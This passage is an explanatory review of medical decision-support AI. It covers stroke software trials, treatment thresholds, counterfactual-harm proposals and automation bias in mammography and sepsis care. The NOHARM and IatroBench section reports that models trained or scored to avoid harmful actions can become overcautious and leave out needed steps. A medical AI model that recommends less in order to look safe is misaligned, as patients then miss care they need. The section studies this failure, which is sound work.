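Among 243 patients who had thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from about 100 minutes. The time to thrombolysis didn't change significantly. The shared app, or knowing that colleagues could now see any delay, may have helped more than the alerts, but the trial can't show which explanation is right.

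It is unclear whether patients were better off. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the software in use were independent, compared with 32% before, but the adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the trial was probably too small to detect the effect of an 11-minute gain.

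Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than 11 minutes could plausibly explain. The later patients were somewhat less likely to have a blocked internal carotid artery, which may explain part of the fall. The trial also included only patients who had thrombectomy, so it can't show whether the software found patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed.

*A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* calls the gap between saving time and preserving patients' function the central unresolved challenge for this kind of software. The software doesn't always save time, either. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a study in which a program for flagging brain bleeds didn't help radiologists report scans sooner.

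### The evaluation across English hospitals

A national audit published in 2024 found that 3.9% of stroke patients in England had a thrombectomy, although up to 15% were probably eligible. Most patients first go to a local hospital that can't do the procedure, so staff there have to spot the blocked artery and arrange a transfer.

In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues used audit data on 452,952 patients at all 107 English hospitals that admit acute strokes. They compared the 26 hospitals that introduced Brainomix's software with the other 81. The "before" period ended in February 2020 and the "after" period began in January 2022.

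| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy, 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Thrombectomy, other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Thrombolysis, 26 evaluation hospitals | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| Thrombolysis, other hospitals | 10.0% | 9.2% |

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) correctly reports that thrombectomy doubled at the evaluation hospitals, but the rate also rose by 62.5% elsewhere. If the evaluation hospitals had kept pace with the others, their rate would have reached about 3.7%, so this comparison supports attributing at most about nine extra thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients to the software. The true effect could be larger, because 69% of the other hospitals had also started using stroke AI by the end of the period, or smaller, because the hospitals were not randomly assigned and the evaluation may have prompted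 other improvements.

Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the 26 hospitals. Doctors used the software for 54% of patients after its introduction, and 5.9% of those patients had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher for patients whose doctors used the software.

The thrombolysis figures are a reason to doubt that number. Patients were about twice as likely to get thrombolysis when doctors reviewed their scans with the software (17.7% against 9.0%). If the software had caused this, thrombolysis should have become more common after hospitals introduced the software, but it became less common, much as it did elsewhere. Doctors probably used the software more often for patients who already looked treatable, which could inflate the thrombectomy result too. A second analysis,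 which weighted the patients to make the two groups more alike, found a 29% increase in the odds of thrombectomy, close to the 24% from the comparison between hospitals.

Among patients whom local hospitals transferred for thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to departure was 128 minutes with the software and 192 without it. Again, the two groups of patients may have differed. *CATalyze-AI* was a before-and-after study of another program, with 265 patients at two "tele-stroke" centres, where remote neurologists make the decisions. Its results were less consistent. With the program, doctors requested a transfer about 7 minutes sooner after the scan, but not measurably sooner after the patient arrived. Thrombectomy nevertheless began about 31 minutes earlier.

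At discharge, 47.1% of the English patients reviewed with AI were independent, compared with 45.6% of the others. In each group, 10.5% died in hospital. Six-month outcomes were available for too few patients to use. Some Brainomix employees co-wrote the study, but an outside evaluation body and independent clinicians did the analysis.

So the software probably gets more patients to thrombectomy, and sooner. But the study counts treatments, so it can't show how many of the extra ones were right for the patient.

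### When another check is worth the delay

When a doctor is ready to treat a suspected stroke, one more check, such as another scan, would protect some patients who don't need the treatment but delay it for everyone who does.

Let p be the probability that the patient has a treatable stroke. Let c be the share of false alarms that the check would catch, H the harm of treating a false alarm, and L the loss to a real stroke patient from the delay. The check pays if

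(1 − p) × c × H > p × L

Suppose the check catches 90% of false alarms, and H is 5 and L is 1. At p = 0.80, the left side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.90 and the right side is 0.80, so the doctor should check. At p = 0.85, the left side falls to 0.675 and the right side rises to 0.85, so the doctor should treat at once. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = cH / (cH + L)

Here that is 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. If the check catches every false alarm, this is the threshold from the prostate example, where delay was cheap and waiting therefore gained a lot. The result is sensitive to the cost of delay:

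| Loss from delay (L) | Check if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 9 | 33% |

The formula assumes that the check never rejects a patient with a real stroke. If it rejects 5% of these patients, and each one rejected loses a benefit worth 10, the average loss per real stroke patient rises from 1 to 1.45. The break-even point falls to about 76%, and the check is no longer worth doing at p = 0.80. An extra check can therefore cause missed actions both by delaying treatment and by wrongly cancelling it.

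The alteplase trials allow a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Patients in the 3-to-4.5-hour group were treated perhaps two hours later than those in the first group, and about 4.6 fewer per 100 made a good recovery because of it. If the benefit falls steadily, a ten-minute check means about four fewer good recoveries per 1,000 stroke patients. That loss may be justified to avoid giving alteplase to a patient with a brain bleed, but not to settle a minor doubt.

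Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, make a similar judgement for American doctors. They recommend rapid thrombolysis within 4.5 hours of onset for eligible patients with disabling symptoms, without advanced imaging to select them. Between 4.5 and 9 hours, or if the time of onset is unknown, they support it only for selected patients and require advanced imaging. The average benefit is small by then, so finding the patients who still have tissue to save matters more.

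Software can change the calculation by reducing L. A program that finishes in five minutes while the team prepares the patient adds almost no delay, so even a modest check is worth having. The hospital can also call in the thrombectomy team on a weak alert and wait to apply the stricter standard until just before the procedure begins.

### What medical language models leave out

Stroke software looks for one condition, but doctors also ask general-purpose language models what to do for a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested how often that advice could cause harm. They built 100 cases from questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields, and made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer.

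The researchers listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 marked severe potential harm, and all three doctors had to agree on that grade. Another AI system then compared each model's advice with the ratings, and agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

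The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The specialised tools, which search medical sources before answering, did best.

Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing. It would have scored perfectly on a safety test that counted only wrong actions, but its advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models.

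If developers try to make medical AI safer by penalising a model for recommending a harmful step but not for leaving out a necessary one, the model can improve its score by recommending less. It may then make more errors of omission, which are already the most common kind. Whether to give harm by action more weight is a separate moral question, but even those who would do so need to measure both.

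Wu and colleagues didn't test whether making a model more cautious causes more omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that grades harm from omission on a scale of 0 to 4, has suggestive results. GPT-5.2 averages about 0.7 on the benchmark's ten "golden hour" scenarios, where early treatment matters most, but 1.8 on nine about harm reduction, a more sensitive subject. Training that makes a model more cautious about sensitive subjects could explain the gap. Differences in difficulty could too, although Anthropic's Opus model had a smaller gap on the same two sets, scoring about 0.5 and 0.7.

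The 80% figure also needs care, because the grading was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a model may have left to the doctor. The ratings measure potential harm, not actual injuries to patients.

In a randomised part of the study, 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for six cases each, and did better with access to GPT-5.4 than without AI. But they also frequently left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. Adding all of the model's suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced better answers than either the doctors or the model gave.

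### Irreversible treatments that can wait

Most irreversible procedures are not emergencies, so treating a painless tooth or an early prostate cancer with the urgency of a stroke would be a mistake. If the burden of another X-ray on the dental patient is 0.01 on the scale used above, the dentist should take one unless the tooth is more than 99.8% certain to need removal. For decisions like these, most patients would want software to be slow to recommend the irreversible step.

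But delay is low-risk only if somebody comes back to the decision. The NOHARM cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, and the models often left out follow-up, among other things. If a program advises waiting and nobody books the next scan, the patient hasn't kept the option of later treatment open. A tumour can spread in that time, which is as permanent as the death of brain tissue in a stroke, though slower.

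## A proposal to count harm done above benefit missed

Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, but many people would still judge a doctor more harshly for killing a patient who would have been well than for failing to save one who was ill. The maxim "first, do no harm" expresses this intuition. An algorithm that maximises expected survival does not reflect it, because it gives equal weight to a life lost to treatment and a life saved by it.

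Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to build the maxim into software. Their algorithm would give extra weight to counterfactual harm, which is how much worse off an action leaves a patient than they would otherwise have been.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For every 100 patients, the results are:

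| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Saved (would have died untreated) | 30 | 40 |
| Killed (would have lived untreated) | 0 | 10 |

The last column assumes that treatment 2 is as likely to kill a patient who would have lived as one who would have died anyway. Both treatments have the same expected survival, but Richens and colleagues argue that doctors favour the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived.

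To measure the difference, they choose a default action, here giving no treatment. The harm to a patient who received some other action is then the average, over the outcomes the patient might have had under the default, of

max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

The max(0, …) sets harm to zero when the patient would have done worse under the default. Those cases count as benefit, which is defined the same way with the two outcomes swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary gain in expected utility, which is 30 lives per 100 patients for both treatments (30 − 0 and 40 − 10).

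The harm-averse objective subtracts the harm a second time, multiplied by a weight λ:

**Score = expected utility − λ × expected harm**

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any λ above zero. Setting λ to 1 makes each life taken count as much as two lives saved.

Penalising every death that follows treatment 2 would be a simpler way to seek the same result, but it could fail if the disease changed. If the disease began to kill everyone who goes untreated, treatment 2 would do no counterfactual harm, because none of its patients would have lived without it, yet the penalty would still count against it. More generally, Richens and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that any objective based only on actions and their actual outcomes will, under some change in circumstances, lead a system to choose a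 needlessly harmful action, even after retraining.

They also tested their objective on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the recommended dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below the best one could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average benefit.

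In this apparently good trade-off, "harm" means having worse symptoms than with no drug, and doesn't include side effects. Lowering the dose by about a tenth took a weight of 100, which suggests that the expected harm was small to begin with. The harm estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would do with and without the drug.

### Asymmetric weights and the treatment threshold

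Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work out what unequal weights do to a treatment rule. They divide patients into four groups: those who would live either way, those who would die either way, those the treatment would save and those it would kill. Let G be the value of saving a patient and L the loss from killing one. If the treatment itself costs nothing, the rule is to treat when

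share saved × G ≥ share killed × L

The overall gain in survival is the share saved minus the share killed, so the same rule can be written as

gain in survival ≥ share killed × (L − G) / G

If L and G are equal, the right side is zero, and a doctor should treat whenever survival improves. If L is twice G, the gain in survival must be at least as large as the share of patients the treatment kills. Treatment 2 passes easily, since it raises survival by 30 percentage points and kills 10% of patients. But if L is more than four times G, treatment 2 fails. If the only alternative is no treatment, half of the patients then die instead of a fifth.

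Giving extra weight to harm done can be the same as using a larger H in the ordinary threshold formula. In the dental example, the harm of pulling a savable tooth was three times the benefit of pulling a doomed one, which gave a threshold of 75%. If the dentist gives harm done double weight, H rises from 3 to 6 and the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. The two methods agree because the tooth's condition determines whether the patient gains or loses from the extraction.

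Counting harm done above benefit missed differs from raising H when a treatment saves some patients with a disease and kills others with the same disease. In Richens and colleagues' example, everyone is ill, so p is 100% and the ordinary formula recommends treatment however large H is. The deaths that treatment 2 causes are part of B, the average benefit to people with the disease, which is the same for both treatments. Raising H therefore can't make the formula favor treatment 1.

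### What a trial can reveal

Randomised trials of treatment 1 and treatment 2 would both find that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. Given those figures, each treatment could kill anywhere from zero to 20% of patients. The share is zero if everyone who would have lived untreated also lives with the treatment, and 20% if everyone who dies after treatment would have lived without it.

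So the trials can't distinguish between the two treatments that the proposal was designed to separate. Post-mortems might show that treatment 2 had poisoned some patients, but not which of them would have survived the disease. This doesn't matter if L is twice G, because the 30-point gain is then enough even if the treatment kills 20%. If L is three times G, the gain has to be at least twice the share killed. That share could be as high as 20%, which would require a gain of 40 points, so the trial doesn't settle the decision.

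Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy. They applied this to the records of 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which a doctor passes a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. Doctors had not assigned the procedure at random. After adjustment for differences between patients, it seemed to raise the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points on average, though it may have helped some people.

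One of their rules limited the procedure to patients whose estimated chance of surviving two months was below a cut-off. When harm and benefit had equal weight, the cut-off was 50% for patients without a do-not-resuscitate order. As the weight on harm rose towards double, the cut-off fell until no patient would have the procedure. When harm had half the weight of benefit, almost every patient without such an order would have it. The recommendations changed less when the comparison was an ideal policy based on knowing each patient's group than when it was a policy of treating everybody or nobody. The choice of comparison policy can determine who gets the procedure, even though it is not a medical fact.

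In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this general approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do harm if doctors use it. They favour ordinary decision theory, which needs only the outcomes that follow each treatment.

### Harm without counterfactuals

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative that trials can measure. A treatment does interventionist harm if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. By this definition neither treatment in the example is harmful, since both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

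Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the interventionist definition is closer to how medical ethics works when outcomes are uncertain. If trials show that two treatments are equally good, a doctor who gives either one has met the standard of due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Anyone who strongly prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2 will find this unsatisfying, but a defender of the definition can fairly ask how a hospital would find out which of the two it was using.

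Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, and Scott Mueller argue that counterfactual analysis can detect harm that ordinary analysis misses. They combine trial data with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the treatment. In their invented example, a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points on average, but the combined data show that it kills 21% of men.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalyse the example and find the same harm without counterfactuals. They split the men by whether they would have chosen the drug. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among those who would have chosen it and raises it by 70 points among those who would not. A doctor can act on this by asking each man whether he intends to take the drug. They also prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's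 assumptions, if either the counterfactual analysis or their own detects harm, the other does too.

The result weakens the claim that doctors need counterfactuals to notice that a drug is dangerous. It doesn't refute the moral view that killing is worse than failing to save, because it is about detecting harm, not how much weight to give it.

Counterfactual harm may be easier to study when the action is advice from software. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), a system can do harm in a case only if the expert would have been right without it. A clinic could get some evidence of whether dentists would have been right on their own by having them record a diagnosis before they see the software's mark.

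### When the harm-averse rule costs lives

Sarvet and Stensrud write that, in general, "more people will die" under a policy that optimises a counterfactual utility. Suppose treatment 2 in the earlier example improves, so that it cures 85% of patients and kills 15%, half of whom would have lived untreated. With λ at 1, it scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, still below treatment 1's 0.8. The harm-averse algorithm would therefore choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with treatment 2.

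A proponent can reply that this trade-off is intended, because deaths that doctors cause are worse than deaths they fail to prevent. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that, except in extreme cases, no one can tell which kind of death a policy caused or prevented. A government that adopted the rule would accept a measurable increase in deaths to avoid a kind of death that nobody can identify.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give a starker example. A person has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6, but may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, the new gun "saves" the player with probability 6/42 and "kills" a player who would otherwise have lived with probability 5/42. If killing counts twice as much as saving, the value of switching is

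0.5 × 6/42 − 1 × 5/42 = −1/21

The rule says to keep the deadlier gun, which is absurd.

Their second example uses the same numbers. An antidote for an otherwise fatal snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different condition. Switching would save more lives, but it would also kill particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. Some reluctance to switch is at least understandable here, whereas the gun example has no such group.

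Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating the result of the gun's spin as random instead of as a fixed fact about the player. Someone using the rule would then calculate the player's chance of survival with each gun before applying the unequal weights. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it is the better choice under the rule.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the original approach. They apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or demand cash bail. About 83% of those released would not be rearrested, compared with 86% of those given bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who minds harm the state causes more than harm it fails to prevent could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues argue that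 weighting harm this way is absurd for the guns because those are the wrong preferences for that choice.

This reply rebuts the charge that unequal weights are always irrational. It is less useful to a hospital, which would have to decide whether a given operation is more like the guns example or the courtroom example.

Koch and colleagues also find a problem with Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution. The original weights apply to life and death, and there are many ways to extend them to probabilities. Two formulas that agree about life and death can recommend different guns. The formula that recommends the safer gun does so by comparing survival rates, so it is no longer harm-averse in this example.

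The proponents concede that trials can always determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is "additive", meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for the outcome under each option. With only two options, every additive utility gives the same recommendations as some ordinary one. So for a choice between treating and not treating, a harm-averse rule either depends on something that trials can't generally measure or gives advice that an ordinary utility could have given. With three or more options, additive utilities can express preferences that ordinary ones can't.

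### Three treatments that beat each other in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection in a paper that shares its main title with the original proposal. They invent three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that hasn't become active, and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
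|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), 1/6 of patients | Still latent (4), 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant infection (2), 1/2 | Cured with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant infection (3), 5/6 | Cured without side effects (6), 1/6 |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. Trials can't show how the same patient would do on each treatment, but they do put limits on the share of patients who would do better. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. So the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so by the same rule the doctor should switch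 back to no treatment.

Circular preferences like these are called intransitive. They arise because the rule counts how many patients gain or lose but ignores how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding some nausea. Giving harm more weight doesn't fix this. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the rule rejects strong antibiotics however the outcomes are paired, even though a sixth of untreated patients die.

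Interventionist harm avoids the circle, because each treatment has one average utility and averages can always be put in order. But the order depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

The objection doesn't apply directly to the measure used by Richens and colleagues, which includes the size of each loss and compares every treatment with the same default. Each treatment therefore gets a single score, and the ranking can't be circular unless the default changes between comparisons.

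Koch and colleagues give a more general reply. Someone who cares about what might have been is ranking each drug together with its alternatives. For them, taking strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing is a different option from taking them when the alternative was weak antibiotics. Once each option includes its alternatives, the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. A doctor can also avoid the circle by scoring all the available treatments together.

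The drawback is that adding a third option can change the ranking of the other two. Suppose the tuberculosis outcomes are independent, and each option's score is the sum of its chances of beating each of the others. No treatment then scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the doctor should give nothing. If weak antibiotics didn't exist, the doctor should give strong ones, which beat no treatment 58% of the time. This reversal may be logically coherent, but it would be hard to explain to a patient.

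### Permanence and counterfactual harm

It is tempting to treat a harm-averse objective as a way to make software cautious about irreversible steps. But permanence is about whether anyone can undo an effect, and counterfactual harm is about whether the patient would have been better off without it. Either can occur without the other:

| | Patient would have done better otherwise | Patient would not have done better otherwise |
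|---|---|---|
| **Permanent** | Removing a prostate with a harmless tumour | Pulling a tooth that was past saving |
| **Temporary** | A week of nausea from needless antibiotics | A short course of antibiotics that cures an infection |

*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes the counterfactual account of harm from a temporal one, in which a person is harmed if they end up worse off than before. A stroke patient left with a weak arm after good treatment is permanently worse off than before the stroke, but the treatment did no counterfactual harm if the patient would have died without it.

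Permanence can still make counterfactual harm larger, since a lifelong loss usually lowers utility more than a brief one, and the utilities should reflect that difference. Giving the loss extra weight because a doctor caused it is a separate moral judgement, and a developer who does both should be able to justify each. Neither step accounts for option value, which depends on what the patient could learn by waiting.

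The threshold also depends on the default action. In the dental example with harm counted double, the threshold for extraction is 86% if the default is to leave the tooth in. If the default is to extract, leaving a doomed tooth in becomes the harm that counts double, and the threshold falls to 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Richens and colleagues allow the default to be standard care, so withholding a clot-dissolving drug from an eligible stroke patient could count as harm done, not just as benefit missed.

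Under the proposal's definition, the default itself can never do harm. If the default for a comatose patient is to continue life support, the objective gives extra weight to the death of someone who would have recovered, but no extra weight to survival in a state the patient would have refused. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that also uses a default level of wellbeing. Roughly, an action is harmful if it leaves the person below that level when another action would have turned out better. Continuing life support could then count as harm, but somebody would have to decide what level to use for a patient who can't be asked.

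## Wrong advice on mammograms: whether a clinician's check catches it

Medical AI will sometimes give wrong advice, however its developers weigh harm against benefit. Many rules let AI advise on grave decisions as long as a clinician reviews the advice, and the law on medical software also relies on this review. The review is a safeguard only if clinicians notice when the advice is wrong. Mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) are good for testing this, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the woman had cancer.

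### The Cologne experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in the breast. A category isn't a diagnosis but helps doctors decide what to do next, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, a North American radiology society.

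The first ten suggestions were all right. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced group was the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated the breast as more suspicious than it was.

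The experienced readers scored 82% with the help of correct suggestions, which may have raised their score above what they would have achieved alone. A wrong suggestion therefore probably lowered their score by less than the full 37 points. It is also fairly reasonable to trust a system that has just been right ten times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The AI's 30% error rate was also high, which exaggerates how often advice would mislead a radiologist. But radiologists might trust a system more if it was hardly ever wrong, and each of its errors would then be harder to catch.

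### Cancers that the software missed

In a newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements both times.

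The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the program got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program (10 of the 14 cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

On the false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the program. Only two did with it, although it had marked three regions. It scored these 35, 35 and 10, which may have reassured the readers.

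We would also expect both changes if the readers had simply become more reluctant to call women back the second time. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so we can't rule this out. The study was a pilot with only ten readers, and its mix of cases was very different from that in ordinary screening.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the program and 0.47 without it. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too little to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the program hadn't marked them.

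The researchers want companies to set their cut-offs so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But they don't want more marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on images with four or more marks and 25 seconds on images with none. A company usually can't reduce missed cancers without adding marks unless it has a better model.

Even so, AI can make radiologists more accurate overall. Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which it did so for 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. That shift of attention helps when the AI has marked the cancer, but it makes radiologists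 more likely to miss a cancer the AI hasn't marked.

As a rough calculation, suppose that readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on cancers the software misses. If the software finds 90% of cancers, it only has to raise readers' sensitivity on those by about 3.6 points to offset the loss. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the program found 26 of 40 cancers (65%), so it would have needed a gain of about 17 points.

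### What a biopsy can catch

Before any surgery, a woman with a suspicious mammogram comes back for more images and, if the doctors are still worried, a needle biopsy. A pathologist then examines the tissue sample. A false mark on the mammogram can therefore cause her some frightening weeks and a needle wound, but it is unlikely to lead to her losing a breast, because the pathologist bases the diagnosis on the tissue, not the AI's score.

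A biopsy won't catch a missed cancer, because nobody takes one from a breast that looks normal. The woman goes home, and in the NHS programme her next routine invitation comes about three years later, when the cancer may have spread.

The biopsy also lowers the threshold for calling a woman back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless recall does 1 unit of harm and finding a cancer early does 50 units of good. The treatment threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 50), so a reader should recall any woman with more than about a 2% chance of cancer. The threshold for removing the breast would be far higher. A reader who becomes more reluctant to recall women because the software flags nothing is therefore making a more dangerous mistake than one who recalls women needlessly.

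A biopsy can confirm that a tumour is cancer but not always whether it would ever have caused the woman problems, as with early prostate cancer. Wrong advice can also change a patient's care after a doctor has read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors in training saw misleading AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that checked only how well its doctors read images would miss these mistakes.

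### Good and poor advice on sepsis

Mammogram readers mostly decide whether a patient needs further tests. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied AI advice about treatment itself. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

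The AI in the study finds 100 similar moments in past patients' care and recommends the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. This advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment. Each doctor decided one case without AI and saw one of three kinds of advice on the others:

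| Advice | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice in these cases was mostly poor, but doctors who got a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did significantly better than doctors who were shown options to avoid. No kind of advice led to significantly better decisions than working alone, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

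Poor recommendations influenced the doctors. With the AI's advice, they chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, and good advice didn't raise this rate significantly more than poor advice did. One participant wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But when the recommendation was poor, many doctors moved only part of the way towards it, for instance by accepting the amount of fluid and adjusting the vasopressors. These neighbouring treatments were top-rated much more often than ones further away.

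Softer advice gave less protection against the AI's errors. When the AI gave doctors several options to consider, they picked one of them in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% without AI, and they couldn't tell good sets of options from bad ones. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, only 4.1% of doctors chose a treatment it had warned against, compared with 15.5% of doctors without AI.

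This is encouraging evidence for the clinician's check, but it comes from only six cases. If the best treatments in those cases happened to be close to the AI's poor recommendations, moving partway toward the AI would look wiser than it usually is. The study also measured outcomes by experts' opinion rather than patients' survival. And a doctor can give a little less fluid than the AI recommends and reconsider in four hours, but an irreversible step such as pulling a tooth can't be done in part. The closest alternative is usually to wait or order another test.

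### When correct advice stops the search

A clinician who catches every error may still make worse decisions with AI, because its advice can make more information seem not worth gathering. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that this can happen even when the advice is accurate and the clinician is perfectly rational.

Their example has three kinds of patient:

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
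|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would do harm | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 |

Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The clinician can investigate before deciding, at a cost that rises with the amount of uncertainty removed. Without AI, investigating is worthwhile. The clinician's decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient, and the investigation costs 0.244.

Now add an AI that identifies every severe patient and never makes a mistake. The clinician treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3, or 0.300 per patient overall. Of the others, a third are mild and two thirds would suffer from the treatment. Telling these two groups apart could no longer gain enough to justify the effort, so the clinician treats none of them. The decisions are now worth 17.6% less than without AI, because nobody looks for the mild patients who would have benefited.

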